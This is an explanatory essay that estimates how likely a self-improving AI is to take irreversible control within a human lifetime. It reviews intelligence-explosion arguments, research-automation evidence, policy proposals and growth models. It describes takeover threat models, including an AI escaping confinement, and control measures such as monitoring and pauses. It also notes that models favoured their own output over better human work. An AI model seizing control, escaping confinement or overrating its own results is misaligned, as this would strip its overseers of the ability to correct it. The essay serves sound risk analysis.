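# How likely is it that a self-improving AI takes control of the reachable universe within a human lifetime?

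## The event being estimated and the conditions it requires

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and progress becomes much faster than human researchers could make it. Some people who study the idea fear an extreme form in which a self-improving AI takes lasting control of everything a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach, and does so within the lifetime of someone now alive. Nobody has observed anything like this, so an estimate of its probability must rest on arguments about its parts.

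Estimates have always varied widely. In 2011 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had warned of the danger for years, put the odds that badly designed AI would wipe out humanity above 10%. The novelist Greg Egan thought such scenarios "immensely unlikely". In the comments on *What To Do* (XiXiDu, 2011), a post on the web forum LessWrong, one person offered, half in jest, to bet against Yudkowsky at 1,000 to 1. After fifteen years of progress in AI, careful people still give figures from near zero to tens of percent. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, answers that skill at tasks a computer can grade need not carry over to the other abilities an AI would need to improve itself.

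### Good's argument, and "foom"

The argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

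Good added that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage usually leave out that condition. Good also thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of quotes from Irving John Good. It wasn't, but his reasoning doesn't depend on the date.

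Most of the later dispute is about a gap in this reasoning. Good showed that each machine could build a better one, but he gave no reason to expect each improvement to be as large as the last. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by 50 points on some scale, and each successor adds half as much as the one before. The improvements never stop, but their total never passes 100 points. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this kind of outcome a "fizzle" and distinguishes it from two others. In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress. In an explosion, one AI reinvests its gains in better algorithms and more hardware so quickly that it gets far ahead of everyone else. Which of the three happens depends on the size of the returns on reinvestment,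 which Good's premises don't specify.

Writers now use "recursive self-improvement" for the loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term very broadly. It covers an AI that builds a new successor as well as one that improves its own files, loops in which humans do almost all of the work as well as those in which AI does all of it, and loops whose gains quickly run out. In this sense recursive self-improvement has already begun, since AI helps to write the code for new AI systems, but an intelligence explosion requires much more.

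"Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. The word became common after Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog in late 2008 about whether a generally intelligent AI could do this. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. In the essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky held that a process good at improving other processes should either flatline or foom when applied to itself, and that progress at anything like the human pace was the least likely result. Hanson had argued earlier in the debate that most tools become effective through thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. On that view, a small team or a single AI working alone has no obvious way to get far ahead of everyone else.

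### Where the light cone comes in

The future light cone of an event is the region of space and time that the event could affect. Nothing travels faster than light, so no intelligence can affect anything outside its future light cone. A being that controlled its future light cone would control everything that it is physically possible for it to control.

The phrase came into this debate through arguments on LessWrong in 2010 and 2011. In the discussion of XiXiDu's post, a commenter wrote that the standard stories have an AI "functionally in control of its light cone" within hours or at most weeks. The commenter doubted these stories, mainly because they thought mathematical limits on algorithms leave too little room for such rapid gains. Another participant defended the timescale by noting that the field of AI was then about half a million hours old and that computer elements can operate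 about a million times faster than people think. If the speed of human thought had been the main limit on progress, a sufficiently capable AI on plentiful hardware might repeat the field's whole history in hours or weeks. The argument depends heavily on that assumption, because research also has to wait for experiments to finish.

*What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a post on the same forum from the same period, used a less demanding definition. It defined the event as self-improvement quick enough to give an AI arbitrarily strong and subtle influence over the world, and considered how this might fail to happen over the next 100 years or so. A century is more than a thousand times as long as a few weeks, so someone can completely reject the overnight story and still have said very little about what might happen by 2100.

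### What counts as the event

Here, an AI has control only if no government, company, rival AI or alliance of them could ever take power back. This is a stricter standard than "take over the world" has sometimes meant. In 2008, Hanson used that phrase about an imaginary company called UberTool, which secretly improves its own tools until it can make a sudden entry into the market. He meant that its costs would be low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Such a firm would be extremely rich, but it would still be subject to laws and face armies it didn't control.

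Within a human lifetime, an AI could conceivably secure a position on and around Earth from which nothing that starts here could later stop it from expanding. The event does not require the AI to have travelled through space by then, because nothing can reach distant galaxies in that time. A probe that left today at the speed of light would be 100 light years away after a century, and the Milky Way alone is roughly 100,000 light years across. The probability of controlling the reachable universe therefore depends mostly on whether an AI takes control of Earth, and then on whether that control lasts and spreads.

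"Within a lifetime" means roughly 40 years (the time left to someone in middle age) to 100 years (the life of a child born now). An intelligence explosion that begins in twenty years would finish within even the shorter period, whether it took five years or ten.

The controller may be a single system or many copies that act as one. Yudkowsky likewise writes of an "agency" to include a well-coordinated group. An AI that took irreversible control would count whatever its motives, even if it then treated everyone kindly. Yudkowsky says a foom is not necessarily bad, since its value would depend on the AI's goals.

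Several other events often pass for this one, and a probability for any of them is an answer to a different question.

The first condition is the arrival of human-level AI, which would not be enough on its own. In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, engineers build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but little comes of it because the easy discoveries are gone and a million such machines accomplish only slightly more than one. Fast economic growth would not be enough either. Hanson has modelled an economy of software copies of human brains that doubles in size within months, even though no agent in it is smarter than a person.

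An AI could also take over without an explosion. Systems that improved at an ordinary pace might come to run so much of the economy and the armed forces that people could no longer remove them. Many who worry about AI consider this danger more likely. This estimate excludes it because it doesn't involve runaway improvement. The probability of an explosion could therefore be low even if the probability of losing control in this slower way is high.

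Human extinction and an AI takeover could happen together, but either could happen without the other. A group of people might use AI to design a disease that kills everyone, leaving no AI in control, or an AI in full control might keep people alive. Yudkowsky's figure of more than 10% was for extinction, so it cannot simply serve as the probability of a takeover through an intelligence explosion.

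Finally, people might control the intelligence explosion. Good hoped they would, which is why the dropped proviso matters. Ord lists some of the means: close monitoring, human control at each stage, a limit on how much capability may rise per month, and pauses when systems reach set levels. If such measures worked, AI might advance enormously and remain under the control of human institutions. If a small group of people used an obedient AI to seize power, that would also be a catastrophe, but the AI would not be in control.

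### The five conditions

For the event to happen, five things must all be true. Each comes with its own question.

1. Automation: will AI become able, within the lifetime window, to do the research that produces better AI?
2. Acceleration: once it can, does each round of improvement make the next one come faster, or do the gains fade?
3. Room to improve: does the acceleration carry AI far beyond human ability before it meets a ceiling?
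4. Control: does one AI system gain enough power to overcome all opposition, and use it to take control from people?
5. Durability: does that control last, and does it extend to everything within reach?

The chain rule of probability joins the answers. Writing P for the probability of the whole event and numbering the conditions as above:

P = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4)

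This is an identity, so it holds whether or not the conditions are independent, and they almost certainly are not. Ord notes that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between the leading AI and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The chance of control is therefore higher in worlds where the loop has accelerated than it is on average across all worlds. Someone who multiplied five unconditional guesses would miss this and could get far too small a number. Someone could just as easily overestimate the chance by imagining a world in which everything has already gone the AI's way, finding each further step natural, and forgetting that the early steps might have failed.

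A commenter under *What To Do* used a similar chain in 2011, with four steps: people write a self-modifying program of human-level intelligence, it improves until nobody can predict its actions in detail, it escapes any confinement, and it is then able to wipe out humanity if it wants to. Provided civilisation survived long enough to build the program, the commenter could hardly imagine a rational estimate of the total probability below 12%. But the list combines acceleration and room to improve into one step, and many sceptics disagree at those points. It also has no step for durability, which is necessary for a claim about the light cone, though not for one about extinction.

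Here, "low" means a probability under about 1%, and "moderate" means about 5% to 50%. Figures between 1% and 5% are neither. The 1% threshold has a precedent in the same 2011 exchange, where Yudkowsky said that if a good argument could bring the chance of extinction by AI under 1%, he would set AI aside until people had dealt with more realistic dangers. Even if the probability is low in this sense, the event can still be worth taking seriously because so much would be at stake.

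### Compute and effective compute

Acceleration and room to improve both need a unit of measurement. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training, running and experimenting on AI systems, and it depends on the number and speed of the chips. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

If a laboratory's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers at once, software that halves the computation each one needs lets the same chips run 2,000, which doubles the laboratory's effective compute. Software that is ten times as efficient lets them run 10,000, a gain of one order of magnitude. Two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100, and three are a factor of 1,000, so when gains multiply, their orders of magnitude add. If the laboratory also triples its number of chips, the total gain is thirtyfold, or about one and a half orders of magnitude.

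The example shows why an explosion might not have to wait for new factories. The extra researchers can improve the software, which lets the same hardware run still more researchers. If the growth comes entirely from better algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays fixed, it is called a software intelligence explosion. Ord cautions that a model of this loop is strictly a model of growing labour, because it adds workers of the same ability rather than cleverer ones. Real systems could also do research on becoming more intelligent, so Ord treats such models as something of a lower bound on what might happen.

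## Estimating whether AI can take over AI research, and how soon

The automation condition holds once AI can do all the research that produces better AI, so that the work would continue at full speed without human researchers. That research includes thinking of ideas, writing code to test them, running experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. AI already writes much of the code, but the condition depends more on the tasks AI does worst, because it isn't met if even one essential task still needs a human.

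### Estimates from the length of the search

For most of the field's history nobody could measure how near AI was to this point, so forecasters had little to go on except how long people had been trying. In 2021 Tom Davidson made a careful estimate from this kind of evidence for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. He asked how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by 2036, defining it as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His estimate was the probability someone should assign if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and had heard each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that it had not yet succeeded.

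Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the share of successes as the chance for the next trial. If each year counts as a trial, then after 64 years without AGI the chance is 1 in 66 for the following year and about 20% for the next 16 years combined. Davidson thought this much too high, because the rule gives a 50% chance of success before any trials have taken place. That would mean the founders of the field should have expected even odds of building AGI within a year.

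He replaced the 50% with a "first-trial probability", which he judged by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to build. His central value was 1 in 300, and he thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable. With the central value, the record starts with one imaginary success in 300 trials. After n years of failure the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + n), and the chance of failing for another k years is

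(299 + n) / (299 + n + k)

With n = 64 and k = 16 this comes to 363/379, or 95.8%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 4%.

The estimated probability is higher if a trial is a fixed percentage increase in research effort or computing power instead of a calendar year, because both were growing quickly and many such trials would occur before 2036. Davidson's central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 8% when he defined trials by researcher-years and 15% when he defined them by compute. He combined the methods, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

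The calendar-year formula, restarted at the end of 2026 with 70 failures, gives about a 10% chance for the next 40 years and 18% for the next 80. Those numbers are reasonable for someone who knows nothing about AI except that it hasn't succeeded yet. Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about what AI systems can do, because he wanted a starting point that such evidence could change. That evidence has grown from little in 2021 to a great deal now.

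### What forecasters expect now

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting events) when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation whose work is mainly non-physical. Assuming that this happens during this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

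The assumption makes these dates seem more certain than they are. A forecaster who gave the milestone an 80% chance of arriving this century, and 2050 as the median date if it does, would be giving it only a 40% chance by 2050. But the milestone also requires far more than automating AI research, because an AI could take over the work of AI laboratories while the best lawyers and diplomats still outperformed it. AI companies have concentrated on coding and mathematics, and they have strong reasons to automate their own work early. The panel's dates are therefore probably too late for the automation condition, perhaps by many years.

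People who work at AI companies expect faster progress. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published surveys of its staff and of US adults in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Anthropic's staff can see unreleased models, but they also work for a company whose value depends on rapid progress.

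### What the tests measure

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, produces the best-known measurements. It pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance falls to 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, which is usually several times less than a person needs.

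Horizons have grown exponentially. The newsletter Understanding AI gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year. If that continued for two more years, the horizon would pass a full working year.

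Successive doublings may not be equally hard, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago, so this easier range cannot explain their latest gains. Nobody yet knows how difficulty changes with length for tasks of several hundred hours.

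A more serious doubt is that the tasks in METR's long-running set are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. The human times come from contractors new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon corresponds to a day's work by a new hire, not by someone who knows the code well. METR has also found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

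The November update added work that requires more judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely cause is that companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer immediately. Checking whether a new research direction was a good choice takes longer. Still, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on the hard-to-score tasks too.

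One such skill is choosing good experiments, which researchers often call "taste". In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested it on eight open-ended AI research tasks. To separate taste from programming skill, they had each participant design the experiments and draw the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

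These results are compatible with METR's because the tasks were different. Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen the research problems, whereas a model that METR asked for new evaluations had to work out what was worth measuring. AI now seems to be better than experts at searching for the answer to a given research question, and much worse at deciding which question is worth pursuing.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found similar weaknesses when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). Its staff graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of an employee, and no model met it on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two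 score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias would be especially harmful in a closed loop, because a system that overrates its own results cannot reliably tell which changes to keep.

Figures from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate what the models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google had reported for real work by their own staff. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If horizons for real work were doubling every 3.6 months, they would close a 33-fold gap in only a year and a half. Naam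 finds that they are growing more slowly than the extrapolations, so the delay could be much longer. But their growth would have to nearly stop to keep AI from taking over AI research within 40 years.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Tests of separate skills do not show how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

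The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI for the work. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

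The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not METR's analytical choices. Different assumptions about the spread of difficulty among tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look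 like a large acceleration.

Most of the team concluded, from this and from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause of the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that share means AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times the old pace. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old one, AI alone has raised it to about 1.24 times.

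Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR wrote that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so the full version would probably not settle the matter.

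Other evidence from the company supports an acceleration of about this size. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research much faster but had not doubled its speed. The confidential version gave a central estimate of slightly under 2x, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

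Some researchers had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But all of the measurements depend on one company's data. Based on the part of the evidence that is public, AI is probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, by somewhere between a slight amount and a factor of three.

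### Why a doubled pace is not full automation

People still do essential work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The doubling concerns well-specified tasks, and AI would also have to take over specifying them.

Individual workers report gains much larger than a factor of two. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. By Anthropic's count, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how such large personal gains could produce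 only a doubling overall. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Her argument starts from effective compute, which grows through better software and more computing power. Suppose each normally contributes half of the growth rate. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If software normally contributes two-thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast.

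Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes for simplicity that the two are equally important:

rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute for experiments, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold gain in labour, which she calls very uncertain. This is close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported.

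That agreement is weak support, because people judge their own productivity poorly and Cotra could have chosen other reasonable assumptions. Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. A METR trial found that AI tools made experienced programmers 20% slower in the first half of 2025. METR began a larger trial that August, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the new data were unreliable and probably understated how much AI speeds developers up.

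Even a real tenfold gain can leave people indispensable. Suppose AI does 90% of a researcher's work instantly and can't do the other 10%. The researcher becomes ten times as fast, but the work still can't be finished without them. To make the researcher a hundred times as fast, AI would have to do nine-tenths of the remaining work, at least some of which is the kind that METR and Epoch AI found it does worst.

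Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. A company could meet it while people still made every important decision.

The share of AI research still done by humans may shrink quickly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. One extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data reaches nearly full automation by the end of 2027. It assumes that the last tenth of the work will be automated at the same rate as the rest. AI's failures on judgement give some reason to doubt this, but they hardly justify expecting a delay of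 decades.

### What could delay automation for decades

A delay of five or ten years makes little difference to an estimate that covers a lifetime. Over a 40-year period, the condition fails only if something prevents the automation of AI research until after 2066.

Technical difficulty could keep AI from taking over AI research for four decades if the kinds of judgement AI still lacks depend on something that current methods cannot supply. AI companies train models on enormous numbers of checkable problems, but nobody has a comparable number of completed research careers from which a model could learn what makes a direction worth pursuing. People acquire this judgement from only a few years of experience, however, so it can be learned from limited data. For the delay to last four decades, researchers would have to keep failing to reproduce it, despite having far more money than earlier generations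 and AI already helping them.

Governments could also choose to prevent automation, and in 2026 this became a serious political question. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

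Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Even over ten generations of models, these waits would add only 20 to 30 months.

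Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed a slowdown that could last longer. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, so progress could stop indefinitely if nobody could show this. But the limits would begin above human ability, and AI might be able to do all AI research before it reached them.

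The most far-reaching bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (*Reason*, November 2026) reports that Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Congress has passed neither. *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that President Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

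Even if AI becomes capable of running AI research, a law might forbid companies to use it for that. A lasting ban counts here as a failure of automation, so the estimates for later conditions don't need to account for it again.

A ban that holds for decades is unlikely but far from impossible. To last 40 years, it would have to survive about ten American presidential elections and bind every country that can train advanced models, including China, whose developers are only months behind the American leaders. Enforcement would also get harder, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result, and inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller installations. But a terrible accident could make a strict treaty popular very quickly, and advanced chip manufacturing is concentrated enough that a few governments could control the supply.

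War or another disaster could also destroy the chip supply or the economy that pays for it. The destruction would have to be very thorough, since an industry can recover from most wars within 40 years.

### A range for this condition

The table gives a range for each way automation might fail to happen. The figures are judgements, and each applies only if the obstacles above it in the table have not prevented automation.

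| Obstacle | Chance that it prevents automation for 40 years | Chance that it prevents automation for 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI never acquires the last research skills | 3–20% | 1–10% |
| A worldwide ban holds | 2–10% | 1–5% |
| War or disaster ends advanced AI development | 1–3% | 1–5% |

With the highest figures for 40 years, the chance of automation is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.97, or about 70%. With the lowest figures, it is 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 94%. For 80 years, the same calculation gives 81% to 97%. A defensible range is therefore 70% to 95% within 40 years and 80% to 97% within 80.

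The lower end suits someone who gives great weight to the failures on judgement and takes the political movement against self-improving AI seriously. It is still far above the 10% that Davidson's formula gives for the next 40 years, because that formula leaves out everything researchers have measured. An estimate much below 70% would require a specific reason to think that progress will stop just short of full automation and stay there for decades. Someone who puts the whole event below 1% must therefore attribute nearly all of its improbability to the other four conditions.

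## Modelling when self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

If AI took over AI research, progress would probably jump to a faster pace. The acceleration condition also requires the pace to keep rising afterwards because each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Better AI does more research, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Economists have models for working out which effect is stronger, and most recent work on intelligence explosions adapts them.

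### One equation, several kinds of growth

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much work. The simplest model of the feedback makes the rate of improvement depend on A alone:

dA/dt = k × A^m

The constant k sets the general speed, and the growth exponent m measures how strongly better AI speeds up its own improvement. If m is 0, there is no feedback, and A rises in a straight line. If m is between 0 and 1, A curves upwards, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If m is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If m is greater than 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and A grows without limit as it approaches a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

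The percentage growth rate of A is k × A^(m−1), so each doubling takes 2^(1−m) times as long as the one before. The research group Forethought estimated in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months. In the table, the first doubling takes six months and m stays constant.

| Growth exponent m | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a 1,000-fold gain (10 doublings) | Time to a million-fold gain (20 doublings) |
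|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 37 years | 1,200 years |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 7 years | 21 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 3.7 years | 5.6 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 1.65 years | 1.71 years |

When m is close to 1, fading and accelerating progress differ less than those terms suggest. With m at 0.9, progress keeps slowing, yet software still becomes a million times as efficient within 21 years. Showing that m is slightly below 1 therefore rules out acceleration in the strict sense but not an enormous gain within a lifetime, while showing that it is about 0.5 would rule out much more. The starting pace also matters. If automation cut the first doubling to one month, every time in the table would shrink to a sixth.

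### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of how research produces new technology, and most recent models of self-improving AI start from it:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for "stepping on toes": researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles the output. With λ at 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for "fishing out", because good ideas get rarer as people use up the obvious ones. With β at 0.5 and a constant staff, the percentage growth rate of A halves when A quadruples.

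If L stays fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β. That is below 1, so progress slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have followed this pattern and kept growing steadily only by putting in more and more research effort.

Automation changes the model because the supply of researchers then depends on the software. If AI does all the work, the amount of research labour is the available compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

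dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, this reduces to the simple equation with m = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra labour from better software more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

### Two quantities called r

Researchers usually estimate the ratio of λ to β, because they can get it from historical data without knowing either number separately. For A to grow steadily under human researchers, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research effort produces λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio, called the returns to software research, or r, is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which is also when m > 1.

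The two numbers are otherwise different, and the literature uses the letter r for both. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord writes r for the exponent, while Forethought writes it for the ratio. They are related by

m = 1 + β × (r − 1)

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 but the exponent m is only 1.1. The infinite series of doublings would then take about 15 times as long as the first doubling. Mistaking r for the exponent would give an estimate of less than 8 times as long, about half the correct figure.

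Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adds another term, because AI research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. If α is the weight of labour in research and the compute for experiments is fixed, then r becomes λα/β, and each doubling takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the last. If labour and experiments matter equally, α is 0.5. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5 as before, r then falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and m from 1.1 to 0.8, so progress that would accelerate if research needed only labour would fade because the supply of compute is fixed.

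### Feedback that changes strength

Any of these exponents can change, so Cunningham and colleagues state the test for a single moment. They ask by what percentage the rate of software improvement would rise if the software became 1% better, counting every way that better software helps. If the answer is above 1%, progress is accelerating at that moment. They stress that fully automating research does not guarantee this.

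They also expect temporary "growth spurts", because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half of the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one by a factor of 1,000 but cannot improve the other, total efficiency slightly less than doubles. Progress could accelerate sharply while AI improved the first process, then stall. A few quarters of acceleration would therefore be weak evidence of an explosion. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in their survey of research on self-improving AI, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, that gains over a few generations of systems do not show that acceleration will last.

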